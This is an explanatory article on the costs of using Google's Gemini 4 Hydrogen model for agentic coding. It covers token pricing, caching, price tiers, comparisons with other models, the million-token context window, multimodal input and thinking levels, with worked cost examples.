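# Gemini 4 Hydrogen as a low-cost model for agentic coding

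## What Gemini 4 Hydrogen is and how it was released

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is a large language model that Google released on 12 November 2026 for everyday coding and for jobs that software agents carry out in many small steps. It is the lowest-priced Gemini 4 model, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026), who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows". On the same day, Google added an option called Orchestrator to its coding tool, Antigravity, which moves a single task back and forth between Hydrogen and the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon.

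Whether Hydrogen is a cheap way to write code at those rates depends on how many tokens a coding job uses. That number is larger than most people would guess because of how coding agents work.

### Tokens and the agent loop

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are units a few characters long, and Google bills by the token. A short English word is often one token, and a long or unusual word is often several. In code, brackets, indentation and variable names all count. Input tokens are the text that goes into the model. Output tokens are the text that comes out, including the reasoning a model generates before its answer. Google Cloud lists the same rate for reasoning as for the answer.

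The tokens used for a single question are easy to count. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog about language models, asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as graphics code. His request used 40 input tokens. Hydrogen, on the "high" setting for how much it reasons before answering, returned 5,311 output tokens in 19 seconds.

Agentic coding is a long chain of calls to the model. When a developer asks an agent to fix a program that misreads dates, for example, the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools, files and a loop to work in) sends the model the request, a page or more of standing instructions and a description of every available tool. The model can't open a file itself, so it outputs a line of structured text naming a tool and a file, and the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. On the next call the model outputs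 an edit, which the harness writes to disk. The model then outputs a command to run the project's tests, and the harness runs it and adds the results to the conversation. If a test still fails, perhaps one about leap years, the model outputs a second edit based on the error message. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the model outputs a closing message with no tool request.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the input to each call has to contain everything it needs. On the fifth call, that could be the original request, the file it opened on the first call and the edit it made on the second. The model therefore processes the record of earlier steps again on every call, and the record gets a little longer each time.

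This adds up quickly. If the opening text is *c* tokens long, each step adds *k* tokens, and the job takes *n* calls, the total input is

*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Take some invented but plausible figures: 10,000 tokens of opening text, 2,000 more per step, 30 calls. The last call contains 68,000 tokens, which is all the distinct text the model ever received. The total over the 30 calls is 1.17 million, so about 94% of the input is text that the model had already processed. If the agent wanders and needs 60 calls, the total rises to 4.14 million, about three and a half times as much for twice the steps. Real harnesses soften this by trimming or summarising old material, and providers bill cached input, meaning text the model has already processed in an earlier call, at a steep discount.

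Some measured evidence for the pattern comes from another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, published what it cost to run Argon through its benchmark, and Willison reproduced the breakdown. The total was $2,407. Storing text in the cache cost $897, and rereading it cost $264. Cached input was $0.10 per million tokens at the time, so Argon reread about 2.6 billion tokens. Its reasoning and answers cost $1,128 at $10 per million, or about 113 million tokens. Argon therefore reread roughly 23 tokens for each one it wrote. The benchmark mixes coding with other kinds of work, so I wouldn't apply that ratio directly to a coding session, but it does show that the amount of resent text can far exceed what the model writes.

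### Hydrogen's place in the Gemini 4 family

Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon* (Riley, 2026) gives the release dates for Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Neon's date and most of the models' roles come from a comparison slide that Google published with Neon and that Willison described on his weblog.

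| Model | First release | Wider release | Role, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September, to vetted cybersecurity defenders | 13 October, to paying developers | Deep reasoning, with faster responses and fewer tokens per turn than Carbon |
| Carbon | 28 October, to vetted cybersecurity defenders | 10 November, to paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers | The hardest long projects and deep research |
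| Hydrogen | 12 November, to everyone | Same day | Fast, efficient everyday coding and agent work |
| Neon | About 18 November, to paying developers and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | Same day | Deep reasoning in software engineering, knowledge work and science |

Google gave Argon and Carbon early to defenders in its Fairwind Program, which gives security specialists a head start with new models. As Riley noted, Hydrogen skipped that stage and went straight to the public, including free users.

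In a launch passage that Willison quoted, Google says Carbon and Argon are for designing systems and for bugs whose cause is hard to find. It says Hydrogen is for writing code, running tests and verifying changes, either alone or as the "high-efficiency execution engine" in a job that several models share. Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) similarly describes the stronger models as suited to jobs that need more thought and Hydrogen to finishing practical tasks with less delay.

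The ranking is less clear in practice. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen来了，所有人都能用*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that Hydrogen scored slightly higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many kinds of test, and that people replying to Google DeepMind's announcement asked what Argon was still for. Six days later, Google's slide listed Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen but not Argon. Willison wrote that the Neon announcement "pretends that Argon doesn't exist".

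*Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) describes Hydrogen as the replacement for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September. "Flash" was Google's label for its fast, inexpensive models, and Hydrogen fills the same role without the name. Most of the speed and quality figures in Google's announcement compare Hydrogen with this predecessor, so they mostly show improvement within Google's cheaper tier. A developer choosing between Hydrogen and Carbon, or between Hydrogen and a rival company's model, needs other comparisons.

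### Where Google made it available

Developers could use Hydrogen from the first day through the Gemini API, which lets their own programs call the model, and in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out and building with models. Google made it available on all AI Studio tiers, including free accounts, while only paying users can access Carbon and Neon there. Businesses could use Hydrogen in Gemini for business and, with an eligible subscription, in Google Sheets.

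钛媒体 reported that free users of the Gemini app get Hydrogen through automatic model selection, while paying users can select it manually. Google also began rolling it out in Search worldwide, in every language available in AI Mode, the conversational part of Search. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Search, called this Search's largest model upgrade so far. So most people who use Hydrogen will probably never write code with it.

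In Antigravity, Google's family of coding products, Hydrogen is available only to subscribers on the paid Google AI Pro and Ultra plans. Free users can still ask Hydrogen coding questions in the Gemini app or call it through the API from another harness. In HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」を発表。日常のコーディングやエージェント作業向けに速度と効率を重視* (2026), Masahide Omura reported finding Hydrogen in both the Gemini app and Antigravity on his personal Pro account and his Google Workspace account.

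Google has not released Hydrogen's weights, so users cannot run the model on their own machines. They have to use it through Google, which sets the terms and prices.

### Reports before the announcement

News of Hydrogen came out shortly before Google announced it. Business Insider reported that Google employees were testing the model on Jetski, an internal development platform. 钛媒体 published a short item on the testing, *谷歌据悉内部测试Gemini 4 Hydrogen模型，主打速度与效率*, at 02:48 UTC on 12 November (10:48 in Beijing). Kavukcuoglu's post and Google's companion post for developers, *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), are both timestamped 18:00 UTC, about 15 hours later.

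One Google engineer had described the model as capable, fast and efficient, and employees who tried it likened it to the Flash series. Williams (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen appears faster and cheaper for coding*, mentions further evidence from outside readers, who had found entries under the identifier "gemini-4-hydrogen" in Google's billing catalogues. His article appeared about half an hour after Google's posts and doesn't date the entries, so it doesn't show how early anyone saw them.

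Before Google confirmed anything, each clue supported only a fairly narrow conclusion. Staff testing shows that a working model exists and roughly what its makers want it for, but not that a release is near or will happen at all. A billing entry shows that the company has at least prepared to charge for the model, but any rate attached to it could be a placeholder or could change on release day.

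Reports of this kind also become outdated quickly. InternetUA's *Google тестує секретну ШІ-модель Hydrogen* (2026), which relays the Business Insider story, was published on the afternoon of 13 November. It still described Hydrogen as a secret model whose release plans Google would not discuss, although anyone with a Gemini account had been able to use it since the day before.

The early clues provide no evidence of whether Hydrogen codes well. The only judgement of quality among them came from an engineer at the company that sells the model.

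### The argument that Hydrogen is cheap

The low token price is the best-established fact about Hydrogen, and it is tempting to go straight from there to the conclusion that Hydrogen saves money. Getting to that conclusion takes two more premises:

1. Hydrogen's token price is low.
2. Hydrogen does not use so many more tokens than the alternatives that the saving is lost.
3. Hydrogen succeeds often enough that failed attempts do not use up what is left of the saving.
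4. Therefore Hydrogen is a cheap way to get code written.

Each premise brings in a different measure. The token price is what Google publishes. The cost per task is the average amount spent on one attempt, whether or not the attempt works. The cost per success is the average amount spent for each task completed correctly, with the failures included. If *p* is the average price of a token, *T* the average number of tokens in an attempt and *s* the share of attempts that succeed, then

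cost per task = *pT*

cost per success = *pT*/*s*

A model can be cheaper per token and per task but still cost more per success. In a made-up example, model A charges half as much per token as model B, uses one and a half times as many tokens, and succeeds on 60% of tasks, while B succeeds on 90%. If B costs $1.00 per task, A costs $0.75. But each success costs $1.25 with A and about $1.11 with B.

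Whether Hydrogen counts as low-cost depends on which model it is compared with. At launch, it cost three quarters as much per token as Carbon, which was then on a promotional rate, and twice as much as the promotional rate for the Flash model it succeeds.

On the second premise, Willison had argued when Argon came out that token prices are hard to compare because what matters is how many tokens a model needs to reach a goal inside a harness. In his pelican drawing test, a drawing cost 23.61 cents with Hydrogen at its highest thinking level and 20.31 cents with Carbon at its highest, even though Carbon's price per token is higher. With only one drawing from each model, this shows that Hydrogen can cost more than Carbon, but not how often that happens in coding.

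Within hours of the launch, a user quoted by 钛媒体 objected to the third premise. The user welcomed finishing 2.5 times faster but pointed out that redoing a wrong answer can cost more than getting one slow, correct answer. The formula for cost per success accounts for this only if somebody notices that the answer is wrong, and it leaves out the time a person spends checking. Another user joked that reviewing the code may now take longer than generating it.

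## Token prices and the bill for a coding session

Google charges five times as much for Hydrogen's output as for its input, at $7.50 and $1.50 per million tokens. Output usually costs more because a model can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Most of the tokens in a coding session are resent text, though, which is billed as cached input at $0.075 per million on Google Cloud, a twentieth of the ordinary input price.

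### Charges and discounts around the list price

The cached rate exists because Google can store the intermediate results Hydrogen computed for a stretch of text and reuse them when the same text comes back. This only works for the part of the input that matches earlier input from the start without a break. If a harness writes the current time into the first line of its instructions, everything after that line counts as new on every call.

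Hydrogen's caching is automatic (Google calls it implicit), and developers can't reserve a block of text in the cache to guarantee the discount. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) puts the minimum prompt for caching at 4,096 input tokens on the Gemini API and 6,144 on Google Cloud. A coding agent will usually exceed either minimum within a few calls, but a small job, such as describing a change in one line, may never reach it.

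From 12 January 2027, Google will also charge $1.875 per million tokens to write text to the cache, which is 1.25 times the input price, according to a footnote in its price list. Anthropic applies the same markup for its Claude models, and its write charge replaces the input price for the stored text. Google's charge probably works the same way. Google lists no write charge for Carbon or Argon.

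The prices above are for Google's global endpoint, which lets Google choose where to process a request. Developers who need a particular region pay 10% more, or $1.65 for input and $8.25 for output.

Speed matters much more. Google has five paid tiers for Hydrogen on the Gemini API:

| Tier | Input | Output | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1.50 | $7.50 | Ordinary requests |
| Batch | $0.75 | $3.75 | Google returns the results later |
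| Flex | $0.75 | $3.75 | Requests can wait when servers are busy |
| Priority | $2.70 | $13.50 | For traffic that must not queue |
| Contributor | $0.75 | $3.75 | By invitation; Google may use the data to improve its products |

Batch is a poor fit for an agent, because each call depends on the result of the one before, so a 30-call job would have to wait for 30 batches. Flex is more useful, at least for unattended work such as an overnight clean-up of old code, but it may not be available everywhere. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists the half-price rates under "Batch / Deferred", and Hydrogen doesn't support the Deferred tier, so Batch is the only half-price option there.

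Developers also can't lower the bill by switching to another company's service, because Google hasn't shared Hydrogen's weights. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price aggregator ModelIndex, lists seven providers for the model, but all seven are Google services in different regions and tiers.

Timed-out requests and searches can also add to the bill. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that return an error, with one exception. Since the day after Hydrogen's release, if an output runs past 32,000 tokens and the request then times out, the customer pays for whatever text is retrievable. Google gives each account 5,000 free search queries a month across its recent models, then charges $14 per thousand. Each paid query costs 1.4 cents, about as much as 1,900 tokens of Hydrogen's output, so an agent that often searches online documentation could spend more on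 searching than on writing.

### Hydrogen's price next to other models

These are the standard prices per million tokens at the start of December 2026, with separate rows where a promotion has just ended or is about to end.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 |
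| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, to 30 November 2026 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | – | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

Hydrogen's price hasn't changed since its release, but it is now cheaper relative to Carbon and Argon, which doubled in price on 1 December while Neon stayed the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). On launch day, Willison (2026), in *Release*, complained that the supposedly cheap model was only 25% cheaper than more capable Gemini 4 models, and expected the gap to make more sense in December. Willison put the coming discount at 75%, but Hydrogen's $1.50 is 62.5% less than the new price of $4.

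The change makes November's cost comparisons between the two models out of date. At the "high" thinking level, Willison's pelican drawing cost 20.31 cents with Carbon at the promotional rate, about five times the 3.99 cents it cost with Hydrogen. The same Carbon drawing would now cost about 40.6 cents, roughly ten times as much as Hydrogen's.

Until the end of the year, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs half as much as Hydrogen for uncached input and output, and the same for cached text, at $0.075. Google will then raise Flash's input and output prices to match Hydrogen's and double its cached rate to $0.15. From January, a coding session that uses the same tokens on both models will be slightly cheaper on Hydrogen.

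Neon costs twice as much as Hydrogen at standard rates. But Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists Neon's Batch and Flex rates at $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, so a developer who can wait can use the stronger model at Hydrogen's standard price.

The models from other companies closest in price to Hydrogen are Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and Hydrogen is a quarter cheaper than either. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists the $2 and $10 rates and a cached rate of $0.20, which Anthropic cut to $0.10 on 7 October when it released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. In *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026), a link to a companion article puts Sol at half the price of Opus 5.5.

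Opus 5.5 costs the same as Carbon does now. Anthropic had already lowered its prices in September. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that input and output prices fell 20% from Opus 5, and the cached rate fell 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20.

Hydrogen is far from the cheapest model available. Willison noted that Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, a fifteenth of Hydrogen's price. Haiku's rate only covers prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer ones cost more, which is a drawback for an agent whose prompts grow as it works. Haiku is also a weaker coder than the models in the table. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own results, Haiku scored 39.2% and Sonnet 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long professional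 tasks at the command line.

Hydrogen's token price is low for a Gemini 4 model but moderate for the market. Developers can choose much cheaper models, so Hydrogen is worth its higher price only if it can do work that those models can't.

### A ten-turn session

The bill for a session is the sum, over all its turns, of the tokens of each kind multiplied by their price. A turn here is one call to the model. If turn *t* uses *C*ₜ cached tokens, *F*ₜ fresh input tokens and *O*ₜ output tokens, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the prices of one token of each kind, then

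session bill = Σₜ (*r*₁*C*ₜ + *r*₂*F*ₜ + *r*₃*O*ₜ)

*Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) applies this to a ten-turn session, using real prices and invented token counts. Each turn has 80,000 cached tokens, 4,000 fresh tokens and 6,000 output tokens.

| | Tokens over ten turns | Hydrogen | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 800,000 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
| Fresh input | 40,000 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
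| Output | 60,000 | $0.45 | $1.20 |
| Total | 900,000 | $0.57 | $1.52 |

For the same token counts, Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.76, Neon $1.14 and Carbon $1.52. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about $0.32 now and $0.63 from January. Haiku 5.5 would cost about $0.11 even if Anthropic gave no caching discount.

Output is less than 7% of the tokens in this session but 79% of Hydrogen's bill, so the bill depends heavily on how much the model reasons before it acts. In Faisal's example for Carbon and Argon, a team running 10,000 turns a month with a large cached prompt pays about $2,280 at December prices, and could pay $3,880 if reasoning doubles the output. At Hydrogen's prices, those bills would be about $855 and $1,455.

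The caching discount is the reason input looks so cheap here. Without it, all 840,000 input tokens cost the full rate:

840,000 × $1.50 per million + 60,000 × $7.50 per million = $1.26 + $0.45 = $1.71

Without caching, the session costs $1.71 on Hydrogen, three times the cached bill, and output's share falls to 26%. Opus 5.5 costs $4.56 without caching and $1.52 with it, so Hydrogen without caching costs more than Opus 5.5 with caching. A harness that keeps changing the start of its prompt, which prevents caching, can therefore waste more money than a developer saves by choosing Hydrogen.

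Caching probably fails for part of a session more often than for all of it. Each turn that misses the cache on the 80,000 tokens adds about 11 cents, so five misses in ten turns double Hydrogen's bill to $1.14. Hydrogen's caching is automatic, so a developer can arrange the prompt to make hits likely but can't guarantee them.

Aleinikov's calculation also leaves out the cost of filling the cache. It treats the 80,000 tokens as cached on all ten turns, including the first, when Hydrogen may not have processed them yet. If they are billed at the full input price on the first turn, the session costs about $0.68. The write charge would raise that to $0.71 from 12 January. On the same assumption, the session costs $1.90 with Opus 5.5, whose write charge of $5 per million tokens already applies. The correction matters most for short sessions, because longer ones spread the same initial cost over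 more turns.

Aleinikov also assumes that the cached text stays at 80,000 tokens, though a real agent's record grows. This simplification has little effect on the bill. If the cached text started at 80,000 tokens and grew by 10,000 with each turn (4,000 tokens of new input plus the 6,000 that Hydrogen wrote), the cached total would be 1.25 million tokens, and Hydrogen's bill would rise from the original $0.57 to $0.60.

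### The assumption of equal token counts

Aleinikov concludes that the session costs 2.67 times as much with Opus 5.5 as with Hydrogen. Hydrogen's input, cached and output prices are each exactly three eighths of Opus 5.5's, so the ratio is the same for a session of any length, with or without caching, as long as both models use the same token counts. The invented counts do affect the total bill in dollars and the share each type of token contributes.

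With the same mix of cached, fresh and output tokens, Hydrogen stays cheaper until it uses 2.67 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 or Carbon, twice as many as Neon, or 1.33 times as many as Sonnet 5.5. Until the end of November, the limit against Carbon was also 1.33. Being somewhat wordier than Sonnet, or trying a few wrong approaches, would be enough to erase Hydrogen's savings over it.

One reason to doubt that any two models use equal numbers of tokens is that a token isn't a standard unit. Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and companies change them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the tokenizer in Anthropic's recent models turns the same text into about 30% more tokens than the one in Haiku 4.5. If Claude's tokenizer produced 30% more tokens than Gemini's for the same code, Opus 5.5 would cost 3.5 times as much as Hydrogen instead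 of 2.67 times. If Gemini's produced 30% more, Opus would cost about 2.1 times as much, and Hydrogen's price advantage over Sonnet would almost vanish.

Anthropic's price cuts show that running costs don't always fall by the same percentage as token prices. Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for most prompts, but *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving at only around 75%. The new tokenizer explains part of that gap, and the higher rate for long prompts may explain more. By contrast, Franzen reported Anthropic's claim that typical workloads cost about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, twice the cut in the list price, because the newer model also needs fewer tokens to finish a task.

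Aleinikov's session may also reread less cached text than typical agentic work does. When Anthropic halved Sonnet 5.5's cached rate, it said most agentic work would become around 20% cheaper. That implies rereading cached text had made up about 40% of a typical bill. In Aleinikov's session, at Sonnet's old prices, it would have been 19%. To reach 40% with the same fresh input and output, each turn would need to reread about 227,000 tokens, or roughly 38 per output token. Aleinikov's session rereads 13 per output token, and Argon's run through the Artificial Analysis benchmark reread about 23. If each turn reread 227,000 tokens, Hydrogen's ten turns would cost $0.68, and output would be two thirds of the bill.

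These costs apply to developers who pay by the token. Antigravity subscribers draw on a quota instead, which runs out sooner when a session is wordy.

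## The million-token context window and multimodal input

Each turn in Aleinikov's ten-turn session uses 90,000 tokens, counting cached text, new input and output. Hydrogen's context window, the most tokens it can take into account at once, is more than eleven times that size. It could hold a whole medium-sized program, though coding agents rarely load one all at once.

### Inputs, outputs and limits

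Hydrogen accepts text, images, audio, video and PDF files, and returns only text. Firerun adds Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files to the list of inputs. Hydrogen can write code for a web page or a drawing, but it can't generate photographs or speech, and Google's Live API for real-time conversation doesn't support it. The range of inputs is still wide for the price, since Aleinikov lists only text and images for Claude Opus 5.5.

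Google puts the window at 1,048,576 tokens (2 to the power of 20), and the input and output have to fit inside it together. The reasoning that Hydrogen generates before its answer counts too, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026), which summarises Google's guide for developers. So for any request,

input + thinking + output ≤ 1,048,576

The input limit is the full 1,048,576 tokens, but a prompt of that length would leave no room for a reply.

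Hydrogen's output limit depends on the kind of request, according to Google's documentation. In an ordinary request, where the developer's program waits for the reply, the model can output up to 65,536 tokens. In a mode Google calls long decode, the output can use whatever part of the context window the input and thinking leave free. With 400,000 tokens of code in the prompt, that is at most 648,576 tokens. Argon works the same way, as 杨 (2026) reported in October in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. Other reports of Hydrogen's limit differ, with Firerun giving 65,536 tokens and Aleinikov giving "up to 1M" through continuation.

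Long decode relies on background execution. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind adds background execution and MCP support to Gemini API* describes this feature of Google's hosted agents as running work without an open connection. At the speed of Willison's drawing test, generating 65,536 tokens would take about four minutes and a million about an hour, which is a long time to hold a connection open. The million tokens would cost $7.50. Apps that call Hydrogen through Firebase AI Logic, Google's toolkit for adding Gemini to mobile and web apps, can't use long decode yet.

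### How much code a million tokens holds

The number of tokens in a line of code varies with the language and the programmer's habits. If an average line has about 35 characters and an average token covers three or four, a line takes about 10 tokens and the window holds about 105,000 lines. It holds about 70,000 lines at 15 tokens per line, which is plausible for code with long names, and about 150,000 at 7.

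That is enough for many internal company tools and open-source libraries, but not for a large product. 杨 reports that Argon, which also has a million-token window, helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code. At 10 tokens per line, even ten million lines would fill the window 95 times, so the model has to work from selected parts of a program that large.

Agents select those pieces with search tools. In September, Google released a version of its hosted Antigravity agent with separate tools for finding files by name, searching the text inside them and opening a chosen range of lines. The agent also edits files by replacing a range of lines, whereas the previous version rewrote the entire file. Hydrogen is now this agent's default model, according to Digital Matters.

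For the program that misreads dates, the model outputs a search for the name of the date-reading function, and the harness returns 30 matching lines. The model then outputs requests for 200 lines from each of three files. At 10 tokens per line, the matches and excerpts total 6,300 tokens, which cost less than one cent as fresh input. Sending a million tokens of code to find the same bug would cost $1.50.

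Searching works less well when the cause of a bug has no obvious connection to its symptoms. For example, a program might show the wrong dates because of a regional setting in a file that never mentions dates. An agent might find that file by following the program's calls, but it might also stop after making a plausible edit in the wrong place. Loading the whole program into context ensures that the right file is included, though the model still has to connect the setting to the bug.

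Google has applied the same selective approach to video. Several Flash models can request transcripts, frames or audio from particular parts of a recording. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos than processing them in full.

An ordinary request can return up to about 6,500 lines of code, far more than an agent needs for a single edit or command. Long decode is more useful for jobs such as translating a whole library into another language in one go.

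However, reasoning can use much of the ordinary limit. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a September clarification that the output cap developers can set covers both thinking and visible text. Google bills the thinking even if the cap cuts the answer short. If the 65,536-token limit works the same way, a request that uses 50,000 tokens on reasoning has room for only about 1,550 lines of code.

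### The price of a full window

Google charges the same rates for Hydrogen however long the prompt is. Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster, lower-cost model for coding* (2026) called this flat pricing. In its May 2026 price list, Google charges higher rates for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Each cell below gives the price per million tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, then for longer ones.

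| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 / $2.50 | $0.125 / $0.25 | $10 / $15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $4 | $0.20 / $0.40 | $12 / $18 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $1.50 | $0.075 / $0.075 | $7.50 / $7.50 |

The higher rate applied to the whole prompt, so a small addition could double the input bill. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 200,000 tokens cost 40 cents and 201,000 cost just over 80 cents. Developers who reserved cached text on the Pro models also paid $4.50 per million tokens per hour of storage, a charge that Hydrogen's automatic caching avoids.

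Flat pricing was already normal for Google's cheaper models. The same list has a single rate for text prompts of any length on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Hydrogen keeps flat pricing, which is still useful to someone comparing it with Claude Haiku 5.5, because Haiku costs more for long prompts.

Suppose a developer loads a million tokens of code into Hydrogen and then asks several questions about it. The first turn costs $1.50 in input. Each later turn that rereads the code from the cache costs $0.075, so four turns cost

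$1.50 + 3 × $0.075 = $1.725

This leaves out the questions, the output and the cache-write charge that starts in January. It also assumes that every turn hits the cache. A turn that misses costs another $1.50, as much as 20 turns that hit.

However, a million tokens of code leave only 48,576 for everything else, so the conversation can't go on for long. If each turn adds 10,000 tokens, as in Aleinikov's session, the window has room for four full turns. A developer who wants a longer conversation has to load less code or let the harness shorten the conversation history.

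### Using what is in the window

A context window limits how much text a developer can send to Hydrogen, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use all of that text well. Google often describes long context by its capacity. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), for example, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as able to process up to three hours of video. That figure doesn't show whether a model would notice an error message that appears for two seconds in the second hour.

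The simplest test of long-context accuracy puts one distinctive sentence into a very long text and asks the model to repeat it. A model can do well on this and still make mistakes with a large program. Code is full of near-duplicates, such as an old version of a function that nobody deleted, and the model has to pick out the one the program uses. Many questions also depend on several passages. If a model uses each relevant passage correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it uses all of them correctly 86% of the time when there are three and 60% when there are ten.

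Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy, even when the prompt contains all the information the model needs. A short prompt with the right files is therefore better than a full window, as long as a person or a tool can identify those files.

It is hard to tell from Google's launch results how much this affects Hydrogen. *速度飙升2.5倍！谷歌再发新模型Hydrogen* (飞野 and 四月, 2026) reports scores for fixing code, automating office work, reading visual documents, operating a computer and doing scientific tasks. None of these scores compares the same task at different input lengths, which would be needed to show a decline.

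A developer can run that comparison on a familiar program, using perhaps 20 questions with known answers. The developer asks them first with only the relevant files, then with a 200,000-token portion of the program that includes those files, and then with 900,000 tokens. Because the relevant files stay the same, a consistent drop in correct answers would point to the extra text. Most of the input can come from the cache if the code comes before the question in each prompt. Input for the two longer rounds would cost about $3.20 if every repeat hit the cache, and $33 if none did.

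Google's hosted Antigravity agent gives a hint about how much of the window is practical to use. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google documented in September that the agent had an input window of about 1,048,576 tokens. At about 135,000 tokens, or 13% of the window, the agent began compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a shorter version. This was before Hydrogen became the default model, and Google may have changed the threshold since.

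Cost alone could justify a low threshold. At Hydrogen's cached rate, rereading 135,000 tokens costs about one cent per turn, while rereading a million costs 7.5 cents. Better accuracy with a shorter record would be another good reason, but the threshold doesn't show how much either mattered to Google. But compaction may omit a detail that turns out to matter, and the next call loses part of its caching discount.

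### Screenshots and documents in coding work

Image input lets the model check a web page after an edit. A page can pass all its automated tests and still have a button that covers the text next to it. If the harness can open a browser, it can take a screenshot and include it in the next call to the model. The model can then correct the layout code, and the harness can take another screenshot to check the result.

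These checks should cost little. Google counts an input image as 560 tokens on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro Image. At that size, 20 screenshots would cost Hydrogen users about 1.7 cents. The actual count may differ because, according to Google's documentation, the number of tokens used for images and documents depends on a resolution setting. A low setting may be fine for finding a missing menu but too coarse for small text.

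Another use is writing code from a document whose layout carries information. A payment company's PDF manual might have a table of error codes and a diagram of when to retry a payment. Software that extracts only the text could mix up the table's columns and would probably lose the diagram's arrows. A model that processes the page as an image may be able to use both the table and the diagram.

The closest evidence for this second use is MKA, a test involving complex visual documents. In Google's results, as reported by 飞野 and 四月, Hydrogen scored 53.4%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 52.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 43.8%.

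Chance could easily explain Hydrogen's 1.4-point lead over Sonnet. If MKA marks each answer either right or wrong, and the two models' results are independent, it would take nearly 10,000 questions to distinguish that gap from luck at the usual 95% standard. It would take only about 200 to do the same for the 9.6-point lead over Terra. So Hydrogen probably does better than Terra on this kind of material and about as well as Sonnet, at three quarters of Sonnet's token price. All three scores are low enough that a developer should check any values the model takes from a manual before relying on the code.

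## Thinking levels and the cost of a whole task

The number of tokens Hydrogen uses on a job depends heavily on its thinking level (low, medium, high or xhigh), which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. In Willison's pelican test, moving from high to xhigh raised the cost of one drawing from 3.99 to 23.61 cents. At Hydrogen's output price, that is an increase from 5,311 to about 31,500 tokens.

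### How the levels work

Hydrogen works through the problem in text before it answers. For the program that misreads dates, it might list three functions that could mishandle leap years and explain why it ruled out two of them. The model then outputs a request to open a file. Its reasoning tends to be longer at higher thinking levels, which gives it more chances to catch a mistake before acting on it.

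Google bills this reasoning as output, which makes sense because the model generates it the same way as the answer. So developers pay the output price for a lot of text they may never read.

Developers choose the level through a field in each request. With some older Gemini models they set a thinking budget in tokens instead, and Google Cloud presents the levels as a simpler replacement. But "high" doesn't correspond to any particular number of tokens, so the bill is harder to predict. Hydrogen no longer accepts budgets. According to Firerun, a request that contains one fails with an error, and so does a request for "minimal", a level that some earlier models had.

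Hydrogen's default thinking level is high, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash's was medium. Firerun points out that if an app never set a level, changing the model name will switch it from medium to high without an error. The developer will only notice slower replies and a larger bill. Until the end of December, the switch to Hydrogen also doubles the price of each uncached token.

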